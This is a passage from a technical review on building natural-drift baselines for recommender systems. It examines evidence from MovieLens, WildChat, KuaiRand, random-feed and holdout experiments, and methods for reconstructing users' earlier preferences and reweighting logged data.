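A new user divides points among groups of films. The site then shows her films that suit her choices, drawn from a restricted pool of mostly well-known ones, and she has to rate 15. After that, she can choose among four recommendation algorithms, which draw on a much larger pool. Each page of ratings influences which films appear on the next. Fan and colleagues analysed 24,812 people who each gave at least 35 ratings, all between 2015 and 2018. About 49% finished within a single day, and 86% within five days. They were rating films from memory, sometimes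 years after seeing them, so the order of the ratings need not match the order of viewing.

Among people whose last rating was in 2018, 89% of the first 15 ratings were for films in the user's three favourite genres, compared with 73% of the last 15. The site was offering a wider choice by the time of the later ratings, and some decline was likely in any case because Fan and colleagues picked the three genres from the first 15 ratings. Someone learning preference dynamics could be badly misled if they took the drop as evidence that interests had broadened. The team regards the figures as a sign of stable preferences and concludes that nobody can infer preference change from this dataset.

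To measure the effect on models, they held out each user's final rating and trained three sequence models, which predict the next item from the order of earlier ones. They then shuffled the order of the training ratings and trained the models again. The table shows how often the held-out film was among a model's top ten suggestions.

| Model | Original order | Shuffled order | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
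| SASRec | 10.3% | 6.0% | 42% |
| TiSASRec | 13.8% | 7.2% | 48% |
| Caser | 7.1% | 3.4% | 52% |

Roughly half of the models' accuracy depends on the order of the ratings. Shuffling alone can't show where that order came from, because it would also reduce the accuracy of a model trained on a real sequence of changing tastes. Attributing the order to the site depends on the team's knowledge of how the site works. When people rate years of viewing in one afternoon, the site's lists are the most likely source of a predictable order.

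The result also suggests another explanation for the high deconvolution scores. The MovieLens datasets that Sinha and colleagues used come from earlier versions of the site, which listed films strictly by predicted rating. Their method may have detected the site's influence on which films people rated, which the site could have had without changing what people liked.

### Breaks in what people discuss with chatbots

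*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) looks for a similar loop between chatbots and their users. Developers train a language model on data from people, the model's answers influence its users, and the next version learns from those users. If this loop reinforces existing ideas, the variety of people's messages should fall, and fall faster when a new version arrives.

Their data come from WildChat, a public dataset collected by a site that offered free access to OpenAI's GPT models in return for permission to share the conversations. It contains 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. The team removed 97,809 conversations that began with the same text as many others, since most of these came from automated use. They used a language model to extract concepts from the conversations, then grouped about 5.4 million of these concepts into a tree, with broad themes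 near the root and specific concepts at the ends of the branches. The main analysis covers only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

Their diversity measure starts by drawing two concepts, $u$ and $v$, at random from users' messages and finding the smallest branch that holds both. With $|\mathcal T|$ as the size of the whole tree and $|\mathcal T_{l(u,v)}|$ as the size of that branch, diversity is

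$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}\left[\,|\mathcal T| / |\mathcal T_{l(u,v)}|\,\right]}{\log |\mathcal T|}$$

$D$ is 0 if all the concepts are identical and 1 if they are unrelated, because the smallest shared branch is then the whole tree.

The team used a regression kink design, fitting one curve to diversity before each version switch and another after it, then testing whether the slope changed where the curves met. Other influences usually change gradually, so a sudden change in slope at the switch would suggest that the new version was responsible. The team had enough data to test three switches, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three, and each change was statistically significant. The evidence is weakest for the last GPT-3.5-turbo switch, where only two of six diversity measures fell significantly and one rose ($p = 0.06$).

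A second analysis estimates the size of the effect within individuals, using the most active 1% of users and controlling for the user, the date, and other factors. Each further version change was associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the decreases were significant: how evenly a user's concepts were spread over topics, and how much the topics differed between conversations. Both fell by about 0.14 standard deviations of the regression's residuals. The main measure fell by 0.12 standard deviations ($p = 0.07$).

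Over the whole year, diversity fell in GPT-4 conversations. In GPT-3.5-turbo conversations, the diversity of all concepts together also fell, but the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts rose. Diversity also tended to rise with use among less active users. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people discover more things to do with a chatbot over time, which would counteract any narrowing. They call their evidence early-stage and say they are not certain what caused the drops.

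One possible cause is the statistical test. Ganong and Jäger (2014), in *A Permutation Test and Estimation Alternatives for the Regression Kink Design*, generated data along a smooth curve with no kink, yet found a highly significant one when they used a standard test that fits straight lines. They recommend repeating the test at many placebo points, where nothing happened, to see whether the result at the real threshold stands out. In American data on unemployment benefits, the changes of slope at real policy thresholds looked much like those at the placebo points. Qiu and colleagues fitted curves, which helps, but a single year of data contains few usable placebo dates.

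Another possibility is that the mix of users changed. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot over six months in 2024. Across all conversations, the share of simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49%, yet individuals' habits hardly changed. The trend came mainly from new users who behaved differently from the start. The regression on individual WildChat users accounts for changes in the mix of users, but it covers only the heaviest users and identifies them by IP address, which several people can share.

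Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat users resemble Copilot's most active users more than its typical ones. This weakens the WildChat study's assumption that WildChat users are similar to GPT users in general. The study's argument for a loop depends on that assumption because OpenAI may not have trained on the WildChat conversations themselves.

People may also respond to differences in what new versions can do. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied 246 WildChat users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The wording of these users' first GPT-4 requests differed more from their last GPT-3.5 requests than those last requests differed from one another. The comparison covers wording rather than ideas, and these users chose to switch rather than receiving an automatic update. But it shows that a change of model can coincide with a sudden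 change in what people write, whether or not the model has learned from them.

### Comparing baselines fitted to different policies

None of these studies examines a natural-drift baseline directly, but an engineer who has fitted one can use the same kinds of evidence to look for contamination. The engineer can start by fitting the model separately to the logs from each recommender policy and comparing the natural resting points. If the baseline describes natural drift, it should not depend on which policy was running when the platform collected the data.

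In the running example, the engineer can apply this check to the two sets of logs used earlier to find the recommender's pull, one with $s = 0.9$ and one with $s = 0.5$. For each assumed pull $r$, the table gives the natural resting point that fits each set.

| Assumed pull $r$ | Resting point from logs with $s = 0.9$ | Resting point from logs with $s = 0.5$ | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (slate left out) | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
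| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The engineer who leaves out the slate gets two different "natural" tastes for the same kind of person, so at least one must be wrong, and in this case both are. The two sets of logs give the same estimate of natural taste only at the true value of $r$.

Disagreement can also come from self-selection or outside events such as elections, and agreement is weak evidence if the policies were similar. For example, with slates of $s = 0.85$ and $s = 0.95$, the model without the slate gives resting points of 0.67 and 0.73. In noisy data, an engineer could easily dismiss the gap of 0.07, although both estimates are at least 0.37 too high.

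### Comparing newcomers with long-standing users

Comparing newcomers with long-standing users requires each person's join date. In the running example, fitting the model to each group separately would show no difference between them. Newcomers who get slates with $s = 0.9$ follow the same rule as everyone else, $0.21 - 0.3u$, so both groups give a resting point of 0.7.

Comparing the baseline's resting point with newcomers' tastes on arrival can reveal past influence. If people drift naturally to 0.7, adults who have never used a recommender should already be near 0.7 when they join. In the example they arrive at 0.3, which the contaminated baseline can't explain.

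The engineer has to measure newcomers' tastes early. Under slates with $s = 0.9$, a newcomer's taste goes from 0.30 to 0.42 after one step and 0.50 after two. If "newcomer" means anyone in her first five steps, the group's average is 0.48, and the gap to long-standing users shrinks from 0.40 to 0.22. Real habits can also form quickly. Zhu and colleagues found that chatbot users settle into their ways of phrasing requests within three to five sessions.

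A gap between the groups may have causes other than the recommender. People who stay for years may have been unusual from the start. Hicke and Tomlinson found that future heavy users of Copilot already behaved differently in their early conversations. People who join this year may also differ from those who joined three years ago. An engineer can reduce both problems by comparing long-standing users with their own first weeks, if the platform still has those records. However, people's tastes also change as they get older.

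### Looking for breaks when the algorithm changed

Platforms usually know when they changed their ranking algorithm. Such a change should not affect natural drift, so the engineer checks whether the baseline's forecast errors suddenly change on that date. Suppose the platform lowers $s$ from 0.9 to 0.5. A model without the slate predicts that a user at 0.7 will stay there, but her taste moves to 0.62 after one step. If the model includes the slate, the engineer looks for a sudden change in the errors that remain.

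News events and changes to the app's design can cause a break on the same date, and a gradual curve can look like a break. The engineer can use the remedy that Ganong and Jäger recommend and run the same test at ordinary dates. If ten out of fifty ordinary dates show a break as large as the real one, the real one is weak evidence of past influence.

The absence of a break is hard to interpret, because the accounts a user follows can prolong an old algorithm's influence. In the earlier example of a long-exposed user who switches to a chronological feed, $s$ falls only from 0.9 to 0.8. Her taste then falls by 0.02 in the first step, although it is 0.40 above its natural level.

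### A contaminated baseline that passes every check

All three checks compare people or periods with different exposure to some influence. They cannot detect an influence that everyone in the data shares.

The constant effect of having any feed at all, described earlier, is an influence of this kind. If it adds 0.02 per step and the engineer's model omits it, a natural resting point of 0.1 looks like 0.3 in the logs from every policy. Changing the algorithm causes no unexplained break, since the users still have a feed. Newcomers from a rival platform whose slates matched their tastes would also arrive at 0.3, as the baseline predicts, because their tastes there changed by $0.1\,(0.1 - u) + 0.02 = 0.1\,(0.3 - u)$ per step. The baseline therefore passes all three checks even though it is 0.2 too high.

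## Reconstructing preferences from before the recommender

If a platform suspects that an old system has influenced its users, it can try to estimate what each user liked before encountering that system and start the baseline there. Carroll and colleagues develop a method for this in an appendix to the 2022 paper, where they concede that users "have already been biased by the previous policies". The method estimates how a user's preferences would have developed under a different policy from her first day.

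### Inferring a user's first preferences

The method builds on hidden Markov models, which describe a state that changes step by step and can't be observed directly. Each state depends on the one before it and produces something observable. Here the hidden state is the user's preferences and anything else that affects how they develop, and the observations are her slates and choices. Smoothing uses later observations to help estimate an earlier state. For example, if a reader picks football stories from her second week to her tenth, she probably liked football in her first week too, even if her only choice that week was a weather report.

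If the engineer knew the rules of change, smoothing would give a probability for each possible initial state $z_0$. The engineer could then run each of these states forward under another policy $\pi'$ and average the results:

$$\mathbb{P}(z_t^{\pi'} \mid \text{history}) = \sum_{z_0} \mathbb{P}(z_t^{\pi'} \mid z_0)\;\mathbb{P}(z_0 \mid \text{history})$$

In practice nobody knows the rules, so Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the smoothing step. The network takes a user's slates and choices from the second step onwards and outputs a probability distribution over her initial preferences. The logs contain no true initial preferences to train on, so the team trains the network as it does the preference-dynamics model, in this case by scoring how well the distribution predicts her first choice.

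The first choice can't be one of the inputs, because the network could then just copy it. But it is still evidence about what she liked, so the team adds it afterwards with Bayes' rule:

$$\mathbb{P}(u_0 \mid x_{0:T}, s_{0:T}) \;\propto\; \mathbb{P}(x_0 \mid s_0, u_0)\;\mathbb{P}(u_0 \mid x_{1:T}, s_{1:T})$$

The last factor is the network's output, and the one before it is the probability that a user with preferences $u_0$ would pick the item she picked. Suppose the network gives a 60% chance that a news reader's taste for sensational stories started at 0.3 and a 40% chance that it started at 0.5. Her first choice was a calm story, which a reader at 0.3 would pick 70% of the time and a reader at 0.5 would pick 50% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.42 and 0.20, so the chance that she started at 0.3 rises to 0.42/0.62, or 68%.

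This formula assumes that the first slate is irrelevant to the user's later behaviour once her initial preferences are known. That is only approximately true even in the paper's simulation, because each slate there affects the user's next preferences.

### Simulating the user again under a safe policy

A second network predicts how preferences develop from a given start. It works like the preference-dynamics model described earlier, but the estimate of the user's initial preferences is an additional input. The team trains it to reproduce each user's actual choices from that estimate and her history up to that point. The full procedure, Algorithm 2 in the paper, then has four steps:

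1. Estimate the user's initial preferences from her real history.
2. Discard that history, and let the safe policy choose a first slate.
3. Predict her preferences, simulate a choice, add the slate and the choice to a new artificial history, and repeat up to the time of interest.
4. Do this many times and average the predicted preferences.

Carroll and colleagues ran a simpler version of this procedure. Their safe policy, the random recommender, shows the same uniform mix of content at every step whatever the user does, so they skipped the simulated choices and had the network predict her preferences directly from a series of uniform slates. Their experiment therefore does not test how well the method works with a safe policy that responds to the user.

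The reconstruction is part of the penalty. While the team trains a new policy on simulated users, the algorithm re-estimates each user's initial preferences at every step, then estimates what she would now prefer if she had seen only random slates.

Discarding the real history also removes changes that no recommender caused. Suppose a reader had a child in her second year on the platform and lost her taste for crime stories as a result. A forecast from today includes that change, but a simulation from her first day does not, so under the simulated baseline her new taste would wrongly count as a departure from natural drift.

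The paper also notes that the first network recovers only a user's initial preferences and misses other parts of her initial state that can affect how she develops. In the simulation, the other relevant part is what she expects future slates to contain, and all simulated users start with the same expectations. The experiment therefore could not show how much this omission matters for real people, who start with different expectations.

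### How accurate the reconstruction was

The team tested the first network on the 2,500 histories held out from training. Its estimates of initial preferences were almost as good as those from exact smoothing with the true dynamics, which are the best possible with the same data. A somewhat wrong choice model seemed to harm these estimates less than it harmed predictions of future preferences.

The test was easy in one respect, though, because all the simulated users started near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°. A network that ignored a user's history and always output 130° would be within 20° of the truth for about two-thirds of them. The paper compares its network with exact smoothing and with random guessing, but neither comparison shows how much the user's own history contributed to the estimate.

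To test the second network, the team simulated the held-out users again under the random recommender from their first step, which is possible only because the users are artificial. The team attributes the somewhat lower accuracy described earlier to the change of policy and to the approximate estimates of where each user started.

### A clean start with uncertain dynamics

In the running example, a successful reconstruction moves the start of the baseline from 0.7 back to 0.3. This lowers the forecast from 0.44 to 0.30 if the dynamics are clean. If they are contaminated, the reconstruction doesn't help, because the simulated user drifts from 0.3 back up to 0.7 as if that were natural.

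To infer the user's first taste, the engineer has to know how tastes change under the slates the user saw. The engineer can learn this from the logs, since every user in them followed the line $0.21 - 0.3u$. But to simulate the user without a recommender, the engineer needs the speed and resting point of natural drift, which can't be learned from logs with a constant slate. The next table uses the five sets of values that fit those logs equally well. Both forecasts are for ten steps from now, and the last column assumes that the user joined years ago.

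| Assumed pull $r$ | Inferred first taste | Forecast starting from today | Forecast starting from her first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 (true) | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

Every row starts from her correct initial taste, yet the range of possible forecasts doubles, from 0.35 wide to 0.70 wide. If the dynamics are wrong, they distort a simulation from her first day over years, rather than over the ten steps of a forecast from today. Reconstructing the start may therefore give an engineer who is unsure of the dynamics a less reliable baseline.

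Inferring her initial taste also depends on having her early records, because nearly all the evidence about it is in her first few choices. Under slates with $s = 0.9$, the difference between two users' starting tastes shrinks by 30% at each step. If the engineer works backwards from a single later measurement, a measurement error of 0.01 becomes an error of 0.06 in the estimated starting taste over five steps and 0.35 over ten.

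### Influence before the first record

Users have usually been influenced before their first recorded choice. A new user may have spent years on a rival platform, and an old user's early records may be gone. Economists call a closely related difficulty the initial-conditions problem. Keane and Sauer (2005), in *A Computationally Practical Simulation Estimation Algorithm for Dynamic Panel Data Models*, explain that the history of the choice process begins before the first period of observed data.

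Economists face this problem when they study whether an experience changes people. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, Heckman (1981) observes that people who have been unemployed, for example, are more likely to be unemployed later. Unemployment may have altered their preferences or opportunities, which Heckman calls true state dependence. Or they may have differed from other people all along in ways that nobody measured, so that past unemployment predicts later unemployment without causing it. The same two explanations are possible for a user who has clicked on sensational news for years.

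Heckman illustrates the two explanations with urns of red and black balls. Each person repeatedly draws a ball from their own urn and puts it back, and a red ball means the event happens. If people differ but experience changes nothing, each urn has its own fixed mixture. If experience changes people, everyone starts with the same mixture, and each red draw adds more red balls.

Suppose an urn represents a person, and drawing a red ball represents an event. The urn starts with one red ball and one black, and gains a red ball after every red draw. After eight red draws, it holds nine red balls and one black. A researcher whose records begin at this point would find a 90% tendency towards the event and might mistake it for a natural trait, although the tendency was 50% before the unrecorded draws.

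Heckman studied the employment of married women using American survey data. Among women aged 45 to 59, Heckman found some evidence that past work made current work more likely, even after allowing for lasting differences between the women. Methods that accounted poorly for those differences greatly exaggerated the effect. Heckman notes that a correct analysis generally requires a person's entire life history, including the years before the survey. The data did not go back that far, so Heckman used a prediction of each woman's earlier work experience, based on other information about her.

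Keane and Sauer review several other remedies:

- The researcher can assume that the process had settled into equilibrium before the records begin. This rules out effects of age and of calendar time.
- The researcher can estimate a separate constant for each person. In most nonlinear models with short records this gives biased results, and people whose choices never change contribute nothing.
- The researcher can approximate the probability of the first recorded state from whatever earlier information exists. In Heckman's simulations this worked better than separate constants, but some estimates were still off by more than 10%.
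- The researcher can take the first recorded choice as given and model how people's lasting differences depend on it, as the econometrician Jeffrey Wooldridge proposed.

Arulampalam and Stewart (2008) compared Heckman's approximation with Wooldridge's method and a third method. None was best in every case, and all three mostly performed well unless the records covered very few periods.

These results are encouraging for an engineer who wants to estimate $k$ and $r$ from incomplete histories, but they help less with the baseline's starting point. An economist only needs to model the first recorded state well enough that it does not distort the other estimates, while the engineer needs to know what the user was like before any influence. If her records begin after years at 0.7, the equilibrium assumption is correct, but the equilibrium is the one the old system produced.

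Heckman also assumes that people's unmeasured characteristics affect their choices but are not affected by past choices. The analysis cannot test this assumption, and if it is false, a real effect of the past can look like a stable difference between people. For example, a user's past choices helped determine which accounts she follows, so the assumption fails if the engineer leaves those accounts out of the model. Old influence would then look like part of her personality.

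The missing years matter less if tastes return to where they were, as with any contaminated starting point. If the surviving records begin 20 steps ago, when her taste was already at 0.7, a simulation that applies clean dynamics from then until ten steps from now ends at 0.32, close to the correct 0.30.

### Reweighting the data to remove feedback

Another approach corrects the data instead of reconstructing the user's past. The most developed example is the causal adjustment for feedback loops that Krauth and colleagues proposed in 2022. It starts from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. Recommendations at one step affect which ratings the platform collects. Recommendations and ratings together determine the system's estimate of what users like, and that estimate determines the next recommendations. The graph has arrows from users' true preferences to the ratings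 at every step, but none from recommendations to true preferences.

In this graph, feedback passes only through the system's previous estimate of users' preferences, $\hat\Theta_{s-1}$. (Here $s$ numbers the time steps.) Adjusting for that estimate is therefore enough to remove the feedback. The method gives each rating a weight of

$$\frac{1}{P(A_s \mid \hat\Theta_{s-1})}$$

where $A_s$ is the recommendation that led to the rating. The platform can calculate this probability because its own system made the recommendation. Suppose the system recommended a horror film with probability 0.5 to Ana, whom it had classed as a horror fan, and with probability 0.05 to Ben. If both rated it, Ana's rating gets a weight of 2 and Ben's a weight of 20. The weights make up for all the people like Ben who never got the recommendation.

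Krauth and colleagues prove that the weighted data give an unbiased estimate of the training objective the system would have had without feedback. The simplest proof requires overlap, which here means that the system could have recommended any set of items to any users at any step. Platforms that never recommend an item twice violate this condition, so the team proves a second version. It requires that every user had some chance of getting every item at some step, that recommending one item does not affect ratings of others at the same step, and that a user would respond to a given recommendation the same way at any time.

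The team tested the method on simulated users. In one test, with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, they trained a model on the first 20 items each user rated. The model's mean squared error on randomly chosen ratings was 2.00 without correction, 1.90 with the best earlier correction and 1.82 with the new one. The method also improved accuracy in two other simulated environments, though training on randomly chosen items usually worked better.

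The correction had mixed effects on how similar users' recommendations became. Where feedback had made them more alike, the correction reduced the similarity. In an environment based on the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, the correction increased it, and so did training on random items, which involves no feedback. The team concludes that recommendations can become more alike for reasons other than feedback.

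### Whether the correction allows preferences to change

The main method of Krauth and colleagues assumes fixed preferences. They sketch an extension in which a user's preferences are a function of time, $g(t, \theta_u)$, but do not test it. The extension also conflicts with the second version of their proof, which requires responses to stay the same over time.

The larger difficulty for a natural-drift baseline is that $g$ depends on time and not on what the user saw. In the running example, a newcomer's taste rises from 0.3 to 0.7 under the old system, and a flexible $g$ would fit that rise perfectly as an effect of time. The weights would not help, because the old system showed $s = 0.9$ with certainty, so every weight is 1 and the data are unchanged.

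Suppose the model included the missing arrow from recommendations to true preferences, and the old system had varied its slates enough for the weights to work. The weights would correct for how the system chose its latest recommendation, but not for how earlier recommendations had changed the user's taste. The result would describe how a user at 0.7 responds to a new item, but the baseline needs to describe what her preferences would have been without the recommender.

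Newer work relaxes other requirements. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, models both what people choose and what the system recommends, so it can estimate demand for a title without the bias that recommendations introduce. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) addresses logs that record what people chose but not what the system showed them. It estimates exposure by assuming that a user probably also saw items similar to the one she chose, very popular items, and the same item at slightly different times. Both methods separate liking an item from having had the chance to choose it. In the example, they would give an engineer a better estimate of the user's present taste, 0.7, but would not explain how she came to have it.

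*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) is more useful for the dynamics. It proposes that platforms record, next to each item shown, another item the algorithm could have shown instead, and how likely each was relative to the other. Many systems choose partly at random, so a platform can sometimes recover this information by rerunning an old algorithm with its logged settings, without new contact with users. The paper shows that such pairs identify the average effect of showing one kind of content instead of another, even if unrecorded factors influenced both the user's preferences and the pair of items.

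Suppose the old system had chosen at random between $s = 0.85$ and $s = 0.95$ at each step. The engineer could then find $r$, and with it $k$ and $m$, by comparing equally inclined users who got different slates. A simulation from the user's first day would correctly give 0.30. But the effect the 2026 paper identifies is an average over content the deployed algorithm might have shown. To simulate the user with calm slates or none, the engineer still has to assume that the same rule holds far outside that range of content.

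## Baselines from random exposure, holdout groups and new users

A platform can avoid much of that extrapolation by observing people whose slates the old system did not choose. It can insert random items into ordinary feeds, keep some users off the recommender for years, or follow new users from the day they join. How much each method helps depends on what the platform randomizes, for how long, and how much recommenders have already influenced the users.

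### Random videos in ordinary feeds

KuaiRand is a public dataset from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users. To build it, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) sampled 7,583 videos, leaving out spam such as advertisements. Each time the app put together a list of videos for one of the chosen users, it had a fixed chance of replacing one video, picked at random, with a random video from the sample. The replacements ran from 22 April to 8 May 2022, without the users' knowledge. The dataset contains 1,186,059 random insertions for 27,285 users, or about 43 each, along with 322 million ordinary recommendations to the same people over a month.

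A random video is a fairer test of what someone likes now, because no algorithm picked it. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, compared how 12,472 KuaiRand users responded to 5,486 videos that appeared both as ordinary recommendations and as random insertions. On average, users watched 34% of a video when it was recommended and 13% when it was inserted at random. The ranking of the 38 content categories changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.78 and seven of the top ten categories in common. An engineer who had only logs of ordinary recommendations would greatly overestimate people's interest in an average video, but would rank the categories roughly correctly.

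Random insertions provide much less evidence about how tastes develop than about present tastes. In the running example, suppose each slate has 100 items and the old system keeps $s$ at 0.9. The platform replaces one item in each slate with a random one from a catalogue that is half sensational. This lowers $s$ by only 0.004 on average, so the user settles at 0.697 instead of 0.700. Her response to the random item is good evidence of her present taste, but her taste keeps developing almost exactly as it would have under the old system.

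The insertions vary independently of the user, so in principle the engineer can identify the recommender's pull $r$ from them. But each one changes her taste at the next step by 0.0008. If measurements of taste vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1, the engineer needs about 245,000 observations with an insertion, and as many without, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Replacing the whole slate changes her taste by 0.08, so 25 observations of each kind would be enough.

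KuaiRand is large enough that such an immediate effect might be measurable. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the data do not record which video each insertion replaced, so an engineer can't tell how much the insertion changed the slate. Gao and colleagues also started with over 200,000 users and dropped everyone who had seen fewer than ten random videos, which probably left mostly heavy users.

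Older datasets are less suited to estimating a natural-drift baseline. Gao and colleagues describe several in which people responded to randomly chosen items. The table compares these with KuaiRand and an earlier Kuaishou dataset, KuaiRec.

| Dataset | What people responded to | Main gap for learning natural drift |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 | 5,400 users rated 10 random items each | No dates |
| Coat | 290 users rated 16 random items each | No dates |
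| Open Bandit | Visitors saw random slates from 80 items | No user identities, so nobody can follow a person over time |
| KuaiRec | 1,411 users responded to all of 3,327 videos | The videos are not a random sample |
| KuaiRand | 27,285 users saw about 43 random videos each | Short, and the rest of the feed stayed personalized |

KuaiRec has an almost complete grid of responses, which *PUID* (2026) uses as an unbiased reference for testing recommenders. But *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) notes that the grid does not represent the full catalogue, and Gao and colleagues suspect the grid favours popular videos.

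*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* describes an experiment in which Netflix randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million each and, for five weeks, showed each group more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows. The purpose was to check a model of demand, but the same design could measure preference change if the researchers kept tracking people's choices after the boosts ended. The boosts were no larger than the variation in Netflix's routine experiments, though, so a forecast for a very different feed would still require extrapolation.

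### Feeds made entirely of random posts

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment that comes much closer to a random-slate baseline. It ran on TipTop, the paper's name for an Indian platform resembling TikTok. From February through December 2023, 2 million randomly chosen users got random posts instead of a personalized feed, while 6 million others kept the usual algorithm. The analysis covers 231,814 active users of the Hindi version.

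People with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts in a month, but became 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. In surveys after the experiment, the two groups' political attitudes were indistinguishable, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a difference of five percentage points. Kalra concludes that existing tastes drive most of what people do on the platform and that changing the feed does little to alter those tastes.

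The result is ambiguous as a natural-drift baseline because the analysis included only people who had been active on TipTop before the experiment began. Their stable tastes may be ones they would have had anyway, or ones that earlier feeds had shaped and that did not fade. The accounts people follow are an unlikely explanation here, unlike on X, because TipTop users rarely follow one another.

The feed was also only partly random. TipTop's algorithm represents each user's tastes as a list of numbers. For the random group, the platform replaced each list with random numbers close to the average user's. Kalra notes that these users in effect saw random draws from an average user's feed. Such a feed ignores individual tastes but keeps what the old system showed people on average. In the running example, where everybody gets $s = 0.9$, such a feed would also have $s = 0.9$, and the baseline would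 be 0.7.

Drawing from the whole catalogue avoids this problem, but random exposure still influences the user. If half the catalogue is sensational, she settles at 0.43 instead of 0.3. She settles at 0.57 if creators have adapted to the old system and the sensational share is now 70%.

Random slates also make people more alike. Suppose one reader's natural resting point is 0.1 and another's is 0.5. With $s = 0.5$, they settle at 0.37 and 0.50, so the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.13. A baseline learned from random slates would then penalize a new system by 0.27 for leaving the first reader at 0.1, where she would be with no recommender. This baseline would serve people with unusual tastes worst.

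Carroll and colleagues regard random slates as only an approximation to natural change. A simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article, shows the kind of error this approximation can introduce. At each step, the system picks articles for a sample of users, who click with a probability that depends on their interests. Users who click become more likely to return, and users become more interested in the type of article they have just seen. The team ran the simulation for 2,000 steps with each of 100 random seeds.

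Even a system that picked articles at random caused some drift in preferences. Exposure is the only thing that changes preferences in this simulation, so users with no recommender would not have changed at all, and all the drift in the random baseline is induced. Treating that drift as natural did little harm in practice. The team trained systems with each of its three estimates of natural preferences, and all of them reduced drift compared with ordinary training. The random-policy baseline did slightly better than holding initial preferences fixed, even though fixed preferences are what users without a recommender would have had.

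An engineer can learn from random slates without treating them as natural. As before, the engineer can combine them with the old logs to get $k$, $r$ and $m$, then forecast with $r$ set to zero. That forecast tends towards 0.3 whatever the catalogue contains, provided the feed affects taste only through what it shows.

### Groups kept off the recommender

Twitter had the best-known long-running holdout group. When it introduced its personalized timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which had nearly 2 million daily active accounts, to a sample of 4% of other users. The study covered tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, personalization increased the reach of the main right-wing party more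 than that of its left-wing rival. In Canada, the increase was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals.

These results concern what people saw. Huszár and colleagues did not report how the two groups' preferences developed. The holdout group was unusually well suited to studying this because its members had never had the ranked timeline, whereas many of the chronological-feed users in the later X experiment had probably used the algorithm before. Following the holdout group's choices since 2016 would have given a baseline whose starting point and learned dynamics were both free of the new ranking's direct influence.

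The algorithm still affected the holdout group's feeds indirectly, because people in the group saw posts that users with the personalized timeline had shared. Huszár and colleagues expect this spillover to make the groups more alike, so that their figures understate the effect of personalization. Suppose that in the running example a chronological feed would have $s = 0.3$ if nobody had the recommender, but other users' sharing raises it to 0.5. The holdout group then settles at 0.43 instead of 0.3, and the penalty for keeping everyone else at 0.7 falls from 0.40 to 0.27. Enlarging the group from 1% to 5% would barely help, since nearly everyone its members follow would still have the recommender. The holdout also did not remove the other algorithms Twitter used outside the home timeline.

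Attrition can distort the baseline in the other direction. The TipTop users who had seen the most toxic posts cut their viewing most when the feed became random, and they were more likely to leave. Suppose half of a holdout group has a natural taste of 0.2 and the other half 0.4. If half of the second set leave because the feed bores them, the average among those who remain falls from 0.30 to 0.27, although nobody's taste has changed. Kalra calculated bounds on the bias from dropout and found them tight, but a group that lasts for years has more time to lose people. TipTop's heaviest viewers of toxic posts also reported spending more time on other platforms, so people in a holdout group can move from one recommender to another.

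Time spent on TipTop fell by 35% in the first month, from about seven hours to four and a half. A platform can accept that loss for 1% of its users, but the engineering is also expensive. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Experiments at these platforms typically last between three days and three months. Long-term holdouts are hard to run, so companies usually reserve them for their most important changes.

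Many holdouts are also unsuitable as natural-drift baselines. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports that Netflix periodically runs "holdback" tests on a small fraction of members to track its long-term progress on personalization. These tests compare one recommender with another, because the changes being tested were improvements to an already personalized service. In other cases, the company keeps updating one side of the comparison. Twitter used the differences between its two groups to improve the ranked timeline, which makes it hard to say which algorithm the comparison evaluates. This matters less for a baseline, because the designers mainly need to know how the holdout group develops.

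A holdout may need to last for years before its results are reliable. Facebook once removed some quality signals, including those that demoted clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active. The workshop participants thought such reversals were rare in general, though more common when a change affects content quality.

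Long experiments on unsuspecting users raise ethical problems. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) describes a confidential company document about a safeguard designed to break up echo chambers of harmful content. TikTok switched it off for 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, to serve as a control group. One of them was a 16-year-old who died by suicide within a month of his selection, after the app had shown him thousands of videos about sadness, loneliness and suicide. According to The Next Web, the test ran for up to a year, and the document recommended limiting future control groups to under 1% of users and seven days. TikTok described the test as routine.

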